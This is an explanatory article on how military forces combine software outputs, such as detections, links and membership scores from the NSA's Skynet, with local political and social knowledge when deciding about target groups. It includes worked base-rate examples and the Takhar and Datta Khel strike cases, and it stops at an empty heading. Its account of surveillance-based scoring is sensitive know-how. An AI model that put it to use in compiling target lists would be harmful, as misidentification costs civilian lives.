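# Combining machine-generated data with political, economic and social context in military decisions about target groups

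## What do software and human analysts each contribute to a decision about a target group?

Military commanders often have to decide whether to strike, detain, influence, protect or negotiate with a target group, or to do nothing. A target group is a set of people who share a membership, a role or a way of behaving, such as an insurgent network, the villagers who feed it or the audience of its radio station. Software now supplies much of the information for these decisions. It finds vehicles in drone video, traces contacts between phones and ranks individuals by their resemblance to known fighters. Human analysts check this output and add the political, economic and social context needed to interpret it and to judge what an action would cause.

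### Who can be a target

The military meaning of "target" is broader than the everyday sense of something to shoot at. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses a definition that includes "any area, structure, object, person, or group of people" against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to produce a physical or psychological effect, such as a changed attitude. A target group may therefore consist of an armed group's members, people who support it with money, food or information, or people whom nobody intends to harm, such as young men whom a leaflet campaign is meant to keep from enlisting.

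Allies disagree about how broadly to define "target". The United States entered a formal reservation to the manual and kept its own definition, under which a target must perform some function for the threat. Germany, by contrast, found the 2021 text too narrow because it read it as limiting targets to the adversary. It held to the previous edition's view that targets could come from any actor in the commander's plan. A neutral tribal council that a force hopes to win over could be a target under the German definition but probably not under the American one. Under either definition, calling a group a target does not establish that engaging it is lawful, and NATO requires a separate legal assessment before any engagement.

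American doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sorts targets into facilities, individuals, virtual entities, equipment and organizations. A militia can therefore be recorded as one organization or as several hundred individuals, and each requires different evidence. A force needs a member's identity and location to find him, while analysts trying to understand the militia need to know what it does, whom it depends on and how it makes decisions. The Joint Chiefs list culture, ideology, social norms and motivation among the influences on a target's decisions, but acknowledge that these can be difficult to identify.

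### What a commander may choose to do

Software can also inform options other than attack, although attack gets the most attention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a survey of military decision software, from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It lists whom to detain, and for how long, among the choices that such software may inform. Influence means trying to change what people believe or do, through broadcasts, leaflets, online messages or meetings. Protection can mean warning civilians away from an area or adding a hospital to a no-strike list. Negotiation often starts with a meeting with an elder or official, which staffs call key leader engagement. Waiting is also an option. The ICRC points to "tactical patience", or slowing down before an attack, as a recognized way to reduce civilian casualties.

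These options are hard to divide into harmful and harmless. NATO warns that a psychological operation can set off deadly riots, and that news coverage of a bombing can sway a population. An archived British manual, *Campaign Execution*, advised planners seeking influence to consider lethal and non-lethal means together from the start.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate the mixture with an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. Intelligence staff tracked their target through intercepted signals, informants and imagery until they found a pattern of behaviour they could exploit. Civil-military and information teams broadcast radio warnings for civilians to avoid the area, put up posters and met local leaders. On the night of 16 September, after an assessment of likely collateral damage, an AC-130 gunship attacked outside a remote village and killed eight people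 whom the force counted as enemy fighters. Teams then arrived with aid packages, medical help and rebuilding work.

The doctrine treats the operation as a success for two reasons. Intelligence indicated that fighters in the area had orders to split into teams of two to five, and the aid had supposedly won over the local population. The change in team size can at least be observed, though smaller teams may also make fighters harder to find. The doctrine gives no measure of local opinion to support the second claim.

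### The targeting cycle

Armed forces make decisions about target groups through the targeting cycle, a repeating staff procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published versions into a single cycle of four phases. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs go back and forth between them.

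The cycle starts with the commander's aim. The commander sets priorities and decides which actions the force may take and who can approve a target. Software contributes little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun judged in June 2025 that using it to shape the goals set by senior people was still more an aspiration than a reality, although computer wargames may indirectly affect those goals.

In the next step, target development, staff treat the adversary as a system, look for the parts that matter to the commander's aim and build a file on each. NATO sets the basic contents of a file as identification, location, function, significance and description. Software can nominate candidates, for instance when someone's pattern of life (the routine movements, contacts and activities that surveillance records) correlates with that of existing suspects. This helps mostly with identification and location.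 Function and significance usually need an analyst, who has to reason from incomplete facts about what a person does and what would change without him. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, American rules say a file should not go to the intelligence agencies for vetting unless it contains notes on collateral damage and on the intelligence that an attack would gain or lose.

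Planners then match available means to the target, and the commander decides and assigns forces. Programs estimate weapon effects and civilian harm and compare possible courses of action. Holland Michel, in the ICRC report, cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut a sixteen-hour process to twenty minutes. During the mission, software may help a unit track a target, for example by sending an alert when a particular phone reaches a particular place.

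Assessment ends one round of the cycle and informs the next. Software can help estimate physical damage fairly quickly. Changes in how people behave take longer to appear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that staffs may need days, weeks or months to tell whether an action has had its intended effect, and longer to identify its indirect effects.

Lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and civil-military staff advise on the civilian population and protected sites. NATO's manual also requires a gender adviser to review a target before it is final, but the United States declined to endorse this requirement. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, repeat an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If the estimate is roughly right, a tool that changes how intelligence staff work will shape the decision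 long before it reaches the commander.

### What the software produces

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the term "support" somewhat reluctantly, because it presumes that the software helps, and they think the software sometimes diminishes the human role.

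Older systems follow fixed rules. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check the formula. Systems that use machine learning derive their own rules from examples. They can cope with messier problems, but users find it harder to tell why a particular answer came out. Machine output, from either sort of system, takes five main forms:

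- A detection marks an object or a person in sensor data. Project Maven, an American programme that started in 2017, applied image recognition to drone video, of which US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours by 2019. A typical result would be a box around a truck.
- A link connects people, places or things. If a suspect's phone repeatedly calls an unknown number, software can tie the owner of that number to the suspect's network.
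- A score puts a number on resemblance. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly searched Pakistani phone records for the travel and calling habits of couriers who carried messages for terrorist organizations, and gave each person a score. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such scores were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.
- A summary condenses many records into a few. A language model might reduce three hundred patrol reports about one town to a single page.
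- A forecast estimates something that has yet to happen, such as where an enemy unit will move tomorrow.

Some systems also recommend an action. The ICRC gives the example of software that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is a threatening enemy tank, then advises a strike with long-range artillery. The percentage applies only to what the vehicle is and does not reflect who lives beside the road or what the strike would do to them.

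### Membership, consequences and judgement

A decision about a target group involves three easily confused questions: who belongs to the group, what a given action would cause, and whether that action is lawful and wise. Answering one well does not settle the others. Detections, links and scores relate almost entirely to membership. Forecasts relate to consequences, though predicting what an enemy will do next is very different from predicting how a district will react to a raid. In the Sami Ghar operation, surveillance addressed membership. The posters, meetings and aid reflected a judgement about consequences, and the check on collateral damage was part of deciding whether the strike should go ahead.

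The lawfulness of an attack depends largely on three duties in the law of war. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks that the force should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the force to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. The ICRC holds that humans must judge whether an attack meets these duties. It says they may take software output into account, but that a commander who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to have met the obligation to assess all the available information.

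A lawful attack can still be a mistake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that poor intelligence or misidentification at the lowest level can feed enemy propaganda and weaken a coalition. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a Pentagon manual on the "negative strategic repercussions" that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have for the United States and its allies.

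### Whether software frees analysts or sidelines them

People who favour these systems start from the fact that surveillance produces more video and intercepts than any staff can review, so they have to be filtered. Blanchard and Bruun describe the hope that software will take over the manual review and give the user the chance to do higher-order thinking. The ICRC accepts that faster and wider analysis could help commanders to comply with the law and protect civilians. Frank Whitworth, as director of the US agency that helps to run Maven, said that its models meet or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That is the agency's assessment of its own tools, and even if it is correct, it covers only identification.

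Critics look at what software leaves for the human to do. Holland Michel argues that a complex system can merge steps that people used to take separately, leaving the user only to decide whether to trust the result. The ICRC warns that the human may become a "rubber stamp", and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, increases that danger. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) fears that casualty estimates and numerical thresholds will turn the legal weighing of civilian harm into arithmetic. Peter Layton argues more broadly in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that decision software gives more weight to what people can count than to what they can only describe. Much of the context that matters about a target group, such as who owes loyalty to whom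 and why, can only be described.

Much of this dispute depends on what a headquarters does with the time the software saves. Analysts will judge better than before if they spend it finding out what a suspect means to his village, but each name will get less thought if the command uses it to lengthen the target list. Good review also depends on having other information to check the output against, since an analyst who sees only the score can do little except accept or refuse it. Layton thinks the designers of these systems can and must choose the balance between human and machine, which would mean that neither result follows from the software alone.

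## How does software turn records about a population into scores and lists?

A membership score is a number that expresses how closely a person's recorded behaviour resembles that of known members of a group. Banks use much the same technique to detect fraud. They train a model on past cases, score new transactions and ask staff to review those with the highest scores. An armed force might use it to turn phone records into a list of people or phone numbers, and Israel's Lavender system reportedly did something similar in Gaza. The most detailed public account of the method is an older one, two sets of slides about Skynet, the courier-finding program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept published them as *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2015) and *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015).

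### From records to a list

Somebody first has to decide which records belong to the same person. Phone networks log numbers, SIM cards, handsets and the masts that carry each call, but linking any of these to a person requires inference. In its courier experiment, the NSA used pairs of phone numbers and SIM card identities. That works well enough when one person carries one phone, but when a family shares a handset or a fighter passes his phone to his brother, the software attributes one person's movements to another. The NSA told analysts to look for handset sharing, apparently as much to find associates as to catch mistaken identities.

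Software then reduces each phone's history to a fixed set of measurements, called features. The courier experiment used 80. The agency's companion slides on behaviour analytics list behaviours of interest: repeated visits to certain places, overnight trips, travel on particular days of the week, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, frequent switching off, and low use with incoming calls only. These features leave out what people said on the phone and why they travelled, so a cloth trader who goes from Peshawar to Lahore every other Sunday can look much like a courier who makes the same trip.

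The model also needs examples of members, meaning people the force already believes belong to the group, generally because it has caught them, intercepted them or heard about them from an informant. Members who have avoided all of this are missing from the examples, and they may well behave differently. Boing Boing (2016) quotes Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as saying that Skynet's model will miss real terrorists who differ statistically from the ones in its training data. The label "member" may also cover a gunman, a paymaster and a cook, and a model trained on all of them together cannot distinguish their roles.

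Everyone else is unlabelled, because a force has no register of confirmed non-members. Developers can draw a random sample of the population and assume that nobody in it belongs to the group, as the NSA did with 100,000 phones. This assumption causes little error when the group is a tiny share of the population. When the group is large, the sample contains hidden members, and training lowers the scores the model gives to people like them.

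Undiscovered members distort the test results too. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of a sample that the developers believe to be innocent, and the model flags 90 per cent of members and 1 per cent of everyone else. The model would flag about 2.8 per cent of the sample, and the developers would think it worse than it is.

Developers can train a model on examples of people who belong to the target group and people who do not. A simple model averages the features of the known members and scores everybody else by distance from that average. The NSA tried this and then moved to a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their results. If four-fifths of the trees classify a person as a courier, the score might be 0.8. This does not mean that the person has an 80 per cent chance of being a courier, because the proportion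 of couriers in the training data is very different from the proportion in the country.

A single score also does not show the reasons behind it. One man may score 0.8 because of his travel and another because he keeps changing SIM cards, and an analyst who has only the score cannot tell which reason applies. Some of the reasons may be poor. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, warned on the ICRC's blog that a system could propose someone as a target because of a remote or irrelevant link to a fighter, such as having gone to the same school.

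Finally, someone chooses a threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list. A lower threshold catches more members of the group but also more people who have nothing to do with it. For a given model and population, moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Staff may instead take the top 100 or 500 scores, in which case the threshold depends on how many names they have time to examine. Either way, if the command passes on only the names, readers of the list can't distinguish someone who barely qualified from someone with the highest score.

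### What share of the list is right?

Suppose a force has such a list and wants to know how many of the people on it are really members. It needs three quantities. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the population that belongs to the group before anyone looks at other evidence. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of members whom the model flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of non-members whom it wrongly flags. Then:

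share of the list that is right = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction counts the members on the list, and the bottom counts everyone on it.

In an invented province of 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 belong to an armed group, a base rate of 2 per cent. A model correctly flags 90 per cent of the members, or 18,000 people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 980,000 adults, or 9,800 people. About 65 per cent of the 27,800 people on the resulting list are members of the group. If the false-positive rate were 3 per cent, the model would wrongly flag 29,400 people and only 38 per cent of those listed would be members, although it would still flag the same 18,000 members.

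The table adds two more invented cases, one with a much higher threshold and one with a smaller armed group.

| Members among 1,000,000 adults | Members caught | Others wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 3% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 38% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 980 | 91% |
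| 2,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |

The higher threshold produces a list with a much smaller share of errors but misses half the group. That might be acceptable to a command that wants a few reliable leads, but it might not be to one that wants to protect a polling station from every possible attacker. In the last row, the model performs exactly as it does in the first, but most of the list is now wrong because the size of the group has changed.

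A 1 per cent false-positive rate means that 1 per cent of the non-members in the population are wrongly flagged, not that 1 per cent of the list is wrong. When non-members greatly outnumber members, the share of the list that is wrong can be much higher. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a commentary on Skynet, compares misreading the rate to a textbook error in medical screening. Suppose an HIV test is right 99 per cent of the time, for people with and without the virus, and one person in a thousand has it. Among 100,000 people, the test correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 999, so a positive result is right only about 9 per cent of the time. A doctor would order a second, different test before starting treatment. Similarly, an analyst can look for evidence that does not come from the same phone records and revise the estimate for that person.

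A force rarely knows any of the three quantities well. Estimates of an armed group's size may differ several times over. The false-positive rate depends on whom the developers used for comparison, as the NSA found with its averaging model. In early tests the agency got an equal error rate of 10 to 20 per cent, meaning that at one threshold the model missed that share of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other people. Its analysts then compared the couriers with users of phones that had been in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, and reported much worse performance. A model that easily separates couriers from foreign visitors may be much less accurate at separating them from Pakistani lorry drivers.

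The errors are also spread unevenly. A list that is 65 per cent correct overall may be almost entirely correct in one valley and mostly wrong in a market town where many people travel for work. The formula gives only an average for the whole list, which is not enough for a commander deciding about one person on it.

### When people change their habits

These methods assume that people go on behaving as they did when the developers collected the training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the safety of military decision software, says that machine-learning systems in general tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from the ones they were trained on. Its civilian example is the 2020 pandemic, when models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail because people's habits had changed.

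War makes habits change faster, and some of the new habits look suspicious. A family that flees its town may share one phone with relatives, buy a new SIM card when the old network goes down, switch the handset off to save the battery and only take incoming calls because it has no credit. It moves at odd times and sleeps somewhere new. Several of these habits are on the NSA's list of behaviour worth examining. The family is only trying to stay safe, but a model's training records from before the fighting would contain few examples of innocent people behaving like this.

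Suppose that fighting in the invented province displaces 200,000 non-members, and the model wrongly flags 11 per cent of them but still only 1 per cent of the other 780,000. It would then wrongly flag 22,000 displaced people and 7,800 others. The overall false-positive rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and the share of people on the list who are actually members would fall from 65 to 38 per cent. Almost three-quarters of those listed by mistake would be people displaced by the fighting.

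Members also adapt, and they have more reason to. They may leave their phones at home, give them to other people or use messengers on foot. If the catch rate in the same province fell from 90 to 45 per cent, only 23 per cent of the people on the list would be members.

Probasco and her co-authors point out that operators can sometimes, but not always, see a system getting worse. This is particularly hard to notice with membership scores, because the software keeps producing a ranked list of the usual length and nobody finds out quickly whether the people on it were members. Retraining on newer records helps only if the force also has new confirmed examples, and it needs examples of how civilians behave in wartime as much as examples of fighters. Probasco and her co-authors recommend careful testing under different operating conditions, so that users know where a system works and where it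 does not. For a war that has just begun, though, the records for such a test may not exist yet.

### Skynet and the journalist

The NSA's courier slides, dated June 2012, describe an experiment. Analysts had a handful of phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to know whether they could find other phones that behaved similarly among about 55 million seen in Pakistan. They chose not to follow chains of calls outward from known suspects, so a phone could score highly without ever having contacted a suspect.

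The analysts had seven pairs of phone number and SIM card. They held back each pair in turn, trained the model on the rest and compared the held-back courier's score with those of random Pakistani phones. For each version of the model, they reported the false-positive rate at the threshold that missed half the couriers. The table in the slides, which the ACLU has also published, gives a rate of 20 per cent for the averaging model using all features and 0.18 per cent for the random forest. When the analysts added more training examples, the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

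Among 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent would wrongly flag about 99,000, and a rate of 0.008 per cent about 4,400. The model catches only half of couriers' phones, so the data would have to include about 8,800 of them for even half of the phones flagged at the lower rate to belong to couriers. Al-Qaeda's senior leaders presumably employed far fewer couriers than that.

The rates are also based on very few cases. With seven couriers, finding or missing one more changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and 0.008 per cent of a test sample of 100,000 is eight phones. Analysts took the extra training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept the phones whose travel looked "interesting", so the examples the model learned from already reflected the analysts' idea of how couriers travel.

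The NSA's analysts also looked at the top of the ranking, where a model can be useful even if any workable threshold produces a poor list. The agency already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, while random selection would have produced fewer than one. Six of the top 100 were under surveillance, about 46 times as many as chance would give. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it does suggest that the scores carried some information.

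But agreement with earlier suspicions is weak evidence that the suspicions were correct, and some of those phones may have been among the examples the model had just trained on. The agency also knew much less about the other 479 phones in the top 500. Another measure, based on how high the held-back couriers ranked among the phones in the smaller test sample of 100,000, became somewhat worse after the analysts added the extra examples. The analysts called the results preliminary and wrote that much work remained.

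The best-known person named in the slides is Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone probably had the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts showed his photograph and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. The Intercept (2015), which broke the story, reported that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organization.

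The score may have been an accurate reading of Zaidan's phone data, but that data would not show that he had a journalist's reasons to travel and make contact much as a courier would. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son and received several of bin Laden's taped messages. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he described journalists as go-betweens for parties that do not talk to each other, and said he had published every interview. American forces later recovered letters in which bin Laden discussed him as a journalist making a documentary, and worried that someone might be tracking him.

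Zaidan's case also cannot count as a success for the model. He already had a number on an American watch list of terrorism suspects when the analysts made the slide, so the government seems to have suspected him before Skynet scored him. The slides contain no evidence for that earlier suspicion. If the suspicion was based on the same contacts and journeys as the score, that would explain why the two agreed.

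Statisticians and journalists criticized Skynet when the slides became widely known. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Ball objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model. He added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it trained on. The first objection is strong. The second appears not to apply, since the slides indicate that the agency left each courier's records out of the training data before scoring them.

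Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup made the more serious accusation in Ars Technica in 2016. They noted that drone strikes in Pakistan had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, and suggested that Skynet might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, possibly leading to their deaths. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the suggestion. But a death toll doesn't show how anyone chose the victims, and the slides are about finding couriers, whom an agency might prefer to follow rather than kill. The Intercept pointed out that the CIA had found bin Laden by tracking a courier.

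Even so, there was some reason for the suspicion. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls, not their content. The NSA would not answer detailed questions about how it used Skynet's results. Its companion slides include a stage at which a human evaluates and prioritizes the travel reports, but they do not show what happened to a name after that.

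Zaidan sued, claiming that his score had put him on an American "kill list". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in June 2018 in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a Skynet list, but called the claim that this had put him on a kill list "mere speculation". She noted that he had not alleged a strike on anyone from the Skynet list. *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that he lost because he could not credibly show an injury, so the court did not have to decide whether the government had targeted him. There is still no public proof that Skynet selected anyone for attack, but the program's secrecy makes it impossible to rule out.

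### What language models add

A scoring model like Skynet's needs columns of numbers, but much of a headquarters' information is in prose, such as patrol reports, interview notes and transcripts of calls. Language models can convert some of that prose into data for scoring. The NSA had to search its reports for the word "courier", whereas a language model could read each report and separate al-Qaeda's messengers from parcel deliveries. It could also make the same mistake across thousands of reports, and every mistake would become a training example for the scoring model.

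Probasco and her co-authors describe early demonstrations in which companies promised a single assistant that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They worry that users will push such an assistant into tasks for which nobody has properly tested it, especially since its conversational manner encourages them to think of it as a companion, though they do not object in principle to language models in military software.

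It is much less clear what armed forces have connected to their scoring systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it difficult to establish which technologies a given military system contains, and outsiders can easily guess wrong. After American forces struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, much of the press coverage was about the possible role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, a Guardian commentary, Baker (2026) argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and blames human decisions over many years. His argument concerns one strike on a building, so it does not show whether language models help to compile lists of people elsewhere.

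If a force adds a language model to a scoring system, an analyst could ask why someone is on the list and get a written explanation. This could be more useful than a bare number, since the explanation might describe the journeys and contacts behind the score and let the analyst spot a bad reason. But unless the language model can also search other sources, the explanation contains no new evidence that the person is a member, so an analyst who treats it and the score as separate grounds for suspicion counts the same phone records twice.

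## What can political, economic and social knowledge reveal that the data miss?

Phone records may show that a man speaks every week to a Taliban commander. He could be the commander's deputy, but he could also be a cousin, the headmaster of a school in the area the commander controls, or a mine owner arguing about what he has to pay the Taliban. All four might get the same score for likely Taliban membership. An analyst who knows the district can often tell them apart, sometimes by asking one well-placed person.

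### Why people outside a group have connections to it

An armed group that holds territory usually has to run it. The Tech (2011), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the Taliban in North Waziristan, a Pakistani district on the Afghan border, settled disputes between tribes over chromite mines and taxed the operators. Work like this needs clerks, and a group that stays long enough may also pay teachers. A teacher paid by the group's education office might phone its officials about textbooks and visit its headquarters every month, so his records might look much like a junior commander's. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities counts someone as a member of a non-state armed group only if his continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. An analyst therefore has to find out what the man is paid to do.

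Relatives keep in touch whether or not they agree about the war. *Afghanistan*, a 2013 article by Kate Clark for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, describes Habib Rahman, a bank worker from Takhar province whose father-in-law, a former Taliban commander, still spoke by phone to a serving one. If Rahman rang his father-in-law, software that traces contacts would place him two steps from the Taliban. Family ties can also be useful evidence. American forces first identified the serving commander through a relative in their custody. How strong that evidence is depends on whether families in the district tend to join the same side or have sons on both.

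People also pay armed groups because it is dangerous to refuse. In financial records, a mine operator's tax to the Taliban can look the same as a sympathizer's donation. The difference matters because forces have put people on target lists for financing an insurgency. Clark quotes a US Senate report in which an officer described a list of 367 people to kill or capture in Afghanistan, including 50 who were links between the drug trade and the insurgency. To tell a partner from a victim of extortion, an analyst would want to know what happens to traders who refuse, whether everyone pays the same rate and what the payer gets in return.

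Finally, informants may falsely accuse their rivals to turn a foreign army against them. Columbia Journalism Review cites Shindand, in western Afghanistan, as a place where people misled American forces this way. Software can make the damage worse if a force records a false accusation as confirmed membership of a target group, because the accusation becomes a training example and the model then looks for more people who live like the accused man. But a raid on the wrong house does not prove that somebody lied. Frontline, an American documentary series, followed soldiers in Khost province who raided the home of a wealthy government supporter because of faulty intelligence. A mistake like that could result from a rival's tip or a wrong address.

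### Takhar, September 2010

Rahman's father-in-law, Zabet Amanullah, died in an American air strike on an election convoy. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) reconstructs what happened from interviews with survivors, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible.

The unit's search began with a detainee, whose information led to a relative, Muhammad Amin. Amin was the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar, meaning he helped run the insurgents' parallel administration there. Analysts monitored his calls and mapped his contacts. According to the passages of Clark's report in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, they came to believe that Amin now had the SIM card for a Kabul number he had previously called, and that he had started to call himself Zabet Amanullah.

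Clark found that Amanullah was a different man, using his own phone and name. He had fought the Soviets, later joined the Taliban and laid down his arms in 2001. He then documented war crimes for a human rights project, as Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* recounts from her biography of him. In 2010 he returned to Takhar to help his nephew run for parliament. On 2 September he was travelling in a six-vehicle convoy covered in campaign placards when aircraft bombed his car on an empty stretch of road. Clark counted ten dead, all civilians, while Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011) gives eight.

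American and NATO officials have consistently rejected this account. ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced that it had hit a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied militant group, who was also the shadow deputy governor. *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011) reproduces the statement, in which ISAF also said that several passengers were carrying weapons. In NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011), a NATO spokesman said that Amin and Amanullah were the same man, that multiple intelligence sources confirmed this and that the force had tracked him for nearly six months. The US military said it had iron-clad proof but could not publish it without exposing its methods.

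One piece of public evidence might support the official version. The Long War Journal (2010) reported that a raid on the Friday after the strike captured a man whom the Taliban had made shadow deputy governor just a day earlier. A sudden vacancy would fit Amin's death, but it could also have arisen if he were only away or his colleagues wrongly believed he was dead.

The evidence that Amin and Amanullah were different people is much stronger. Michael Semple, a specialist on the Taliban then at Harvard, interviewed Amin in Pakistan about six months after the strike. Amin carried an identity card in that name, and the family details he gave matched those in the special forces' notes. He also said he had spoken to Amanullah by phone about two days before the attack, though only his word supports this. Unless the secret evidence is extraordinary, the force killed the wrong man.

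The mistake seems to have occurred when analysts attached Amin's identity to Amanullah's SIM card. Foust (2011) reports in *Pretty Unreal* that a senior officer told Clark's organization the unit was "not tracking the names" but "targeting the telephones". Six months of accurate tracking could not correct the error, because it only made Amanullah's location more certain. Several sources of intelligence would not have helped either if they all followed the same phone. When Amanullah answered a call with his own name, the people listening took it for an alias.

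Someone who knew Takhar could have corrected the military in minutes. Amanullah was famous in the province, had contacts at the presidential palace and had appeared regularly in local media during the campaign. Clark's main criticism, according to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, is that the military did not check its phone data against human sources, when election coverage on national television would have been enough. General David Petraeus, who commanded the force, told reporters that it had never understood Afghanistan's local circumstances as well as it came to understand Iraq's, including "which tribe was which".

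Correctly identifying Amanullah would not have shown who the other people in his car were. Clark says that the military simply assumed they were Taliban too. Her report suggests that officers treated closeness to a target as evidence of being a fighter, although a campaign agent naturally travels with campaign workers, and several of these were his relatives.

### Datta Khel, March 2011

On 17 March 2011, missiles from an American drone hit a jirga in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. A jirga is a traditional council that resolves disputes. According to Newsline's *Hi-Tech and High Risk*, part of the Madakhel Wazir tribe had met because a contractor, Sharbat Khan, held a lease to mine chromite in a hill the tribe owned collectively, and the clans disagreed about their shares.

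Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, has collected the competing accounts. About forty men sat in two large circles in a bus depot. They included tribal elders, government officials and khassadars, who were members of an armed tribal police force managed by the government. Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, Pakistan's commander in Waziristan at the time, said the army had received the request for the meeting ten days earlier. The first missile struck one circle, and at least one more struck the other. Airwars reports that Haji Babat, one of the dead, had been a khassadar for seven or eight years and that local people turned to him for help resolving problems.

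American officials insisted that the strike had killed only militants. One told the *New York Times* that the men "weren't gathering for a bake sale". A later statement described a large group of heavily armed men, some clearly connected to al-Qaeda and all behaving like al-Qaeda-linked militants. Officials also estimated that about half as many people had died as villagers claimed, based on the number visible on their surveillance video.

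Some of the men were Taliban. The Associated Press concluded from its field research that only four were. Taliban sources said 12 of the 26 dead were members, and an intelligence official quoted by The Tech said 13 of the 32 people present were. On each of these counts, most of the men did not belong to the Taliban. In an internal Pakistani record, which journalists published in 2014, officials listed 41 dead and feared that all of them were local tribesmen. Because officials compiled that record for internal use, it deserves more weight than the public protests of Pakistani politicians, who had their own reasons to condemn Washington.

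The American statement relies on resemblance, as a membership score does, although there is no public information on whether software picked out the gathering. Seen from the air, armed men sitting with known fighters could equally be holding a meeting of commanders or a jirga, since police in the district carry weapons and the Taliban mediate disputes about mines there.

Carrying a weapon is stronger evidence that a man is a fighter when few other men carry one. Suppose that 2 per cent of the men in a district are fighters and 80 per cent of fighters carry rifles. If only 2 per cent of other men carry rifles, seeing one raises the chance that a man is a fighter from 2 to about 45 per cent. If 60 per cent of other men carry them, the chance rises only to about 2.6 per cent. A drone would record the same image in either case, so an analyst has to learn the local custom from another source.

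Better knowledge of jirgas might not have prevented this strike. Airwars records reports that the US ambassador tried to stop it and the head of the CIA overruled him. It also cites a report that an American official called the attack retaliation for Pakistan's imprisonment of Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor released one or two days before the strike, depending on the account. If anger influenced the decision, an accurate description of the meeting would have had less effect on it.

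British courts have not tested the facts of either strike. Clark's *The Takhar Case* explains that a judge dismissed Rahman's claim because there was too little evidence that a British police agency had helped to compile the target list. The son of Malik Daud Khan, who led the jirga, challenged Britain's alleged help with drone strikes, but Leigh Day's *UK Courts do not have jurisdiction on drone strike legal case* reports that the court declined to decide whether such help was lawful.

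### Checklists for local knowledge

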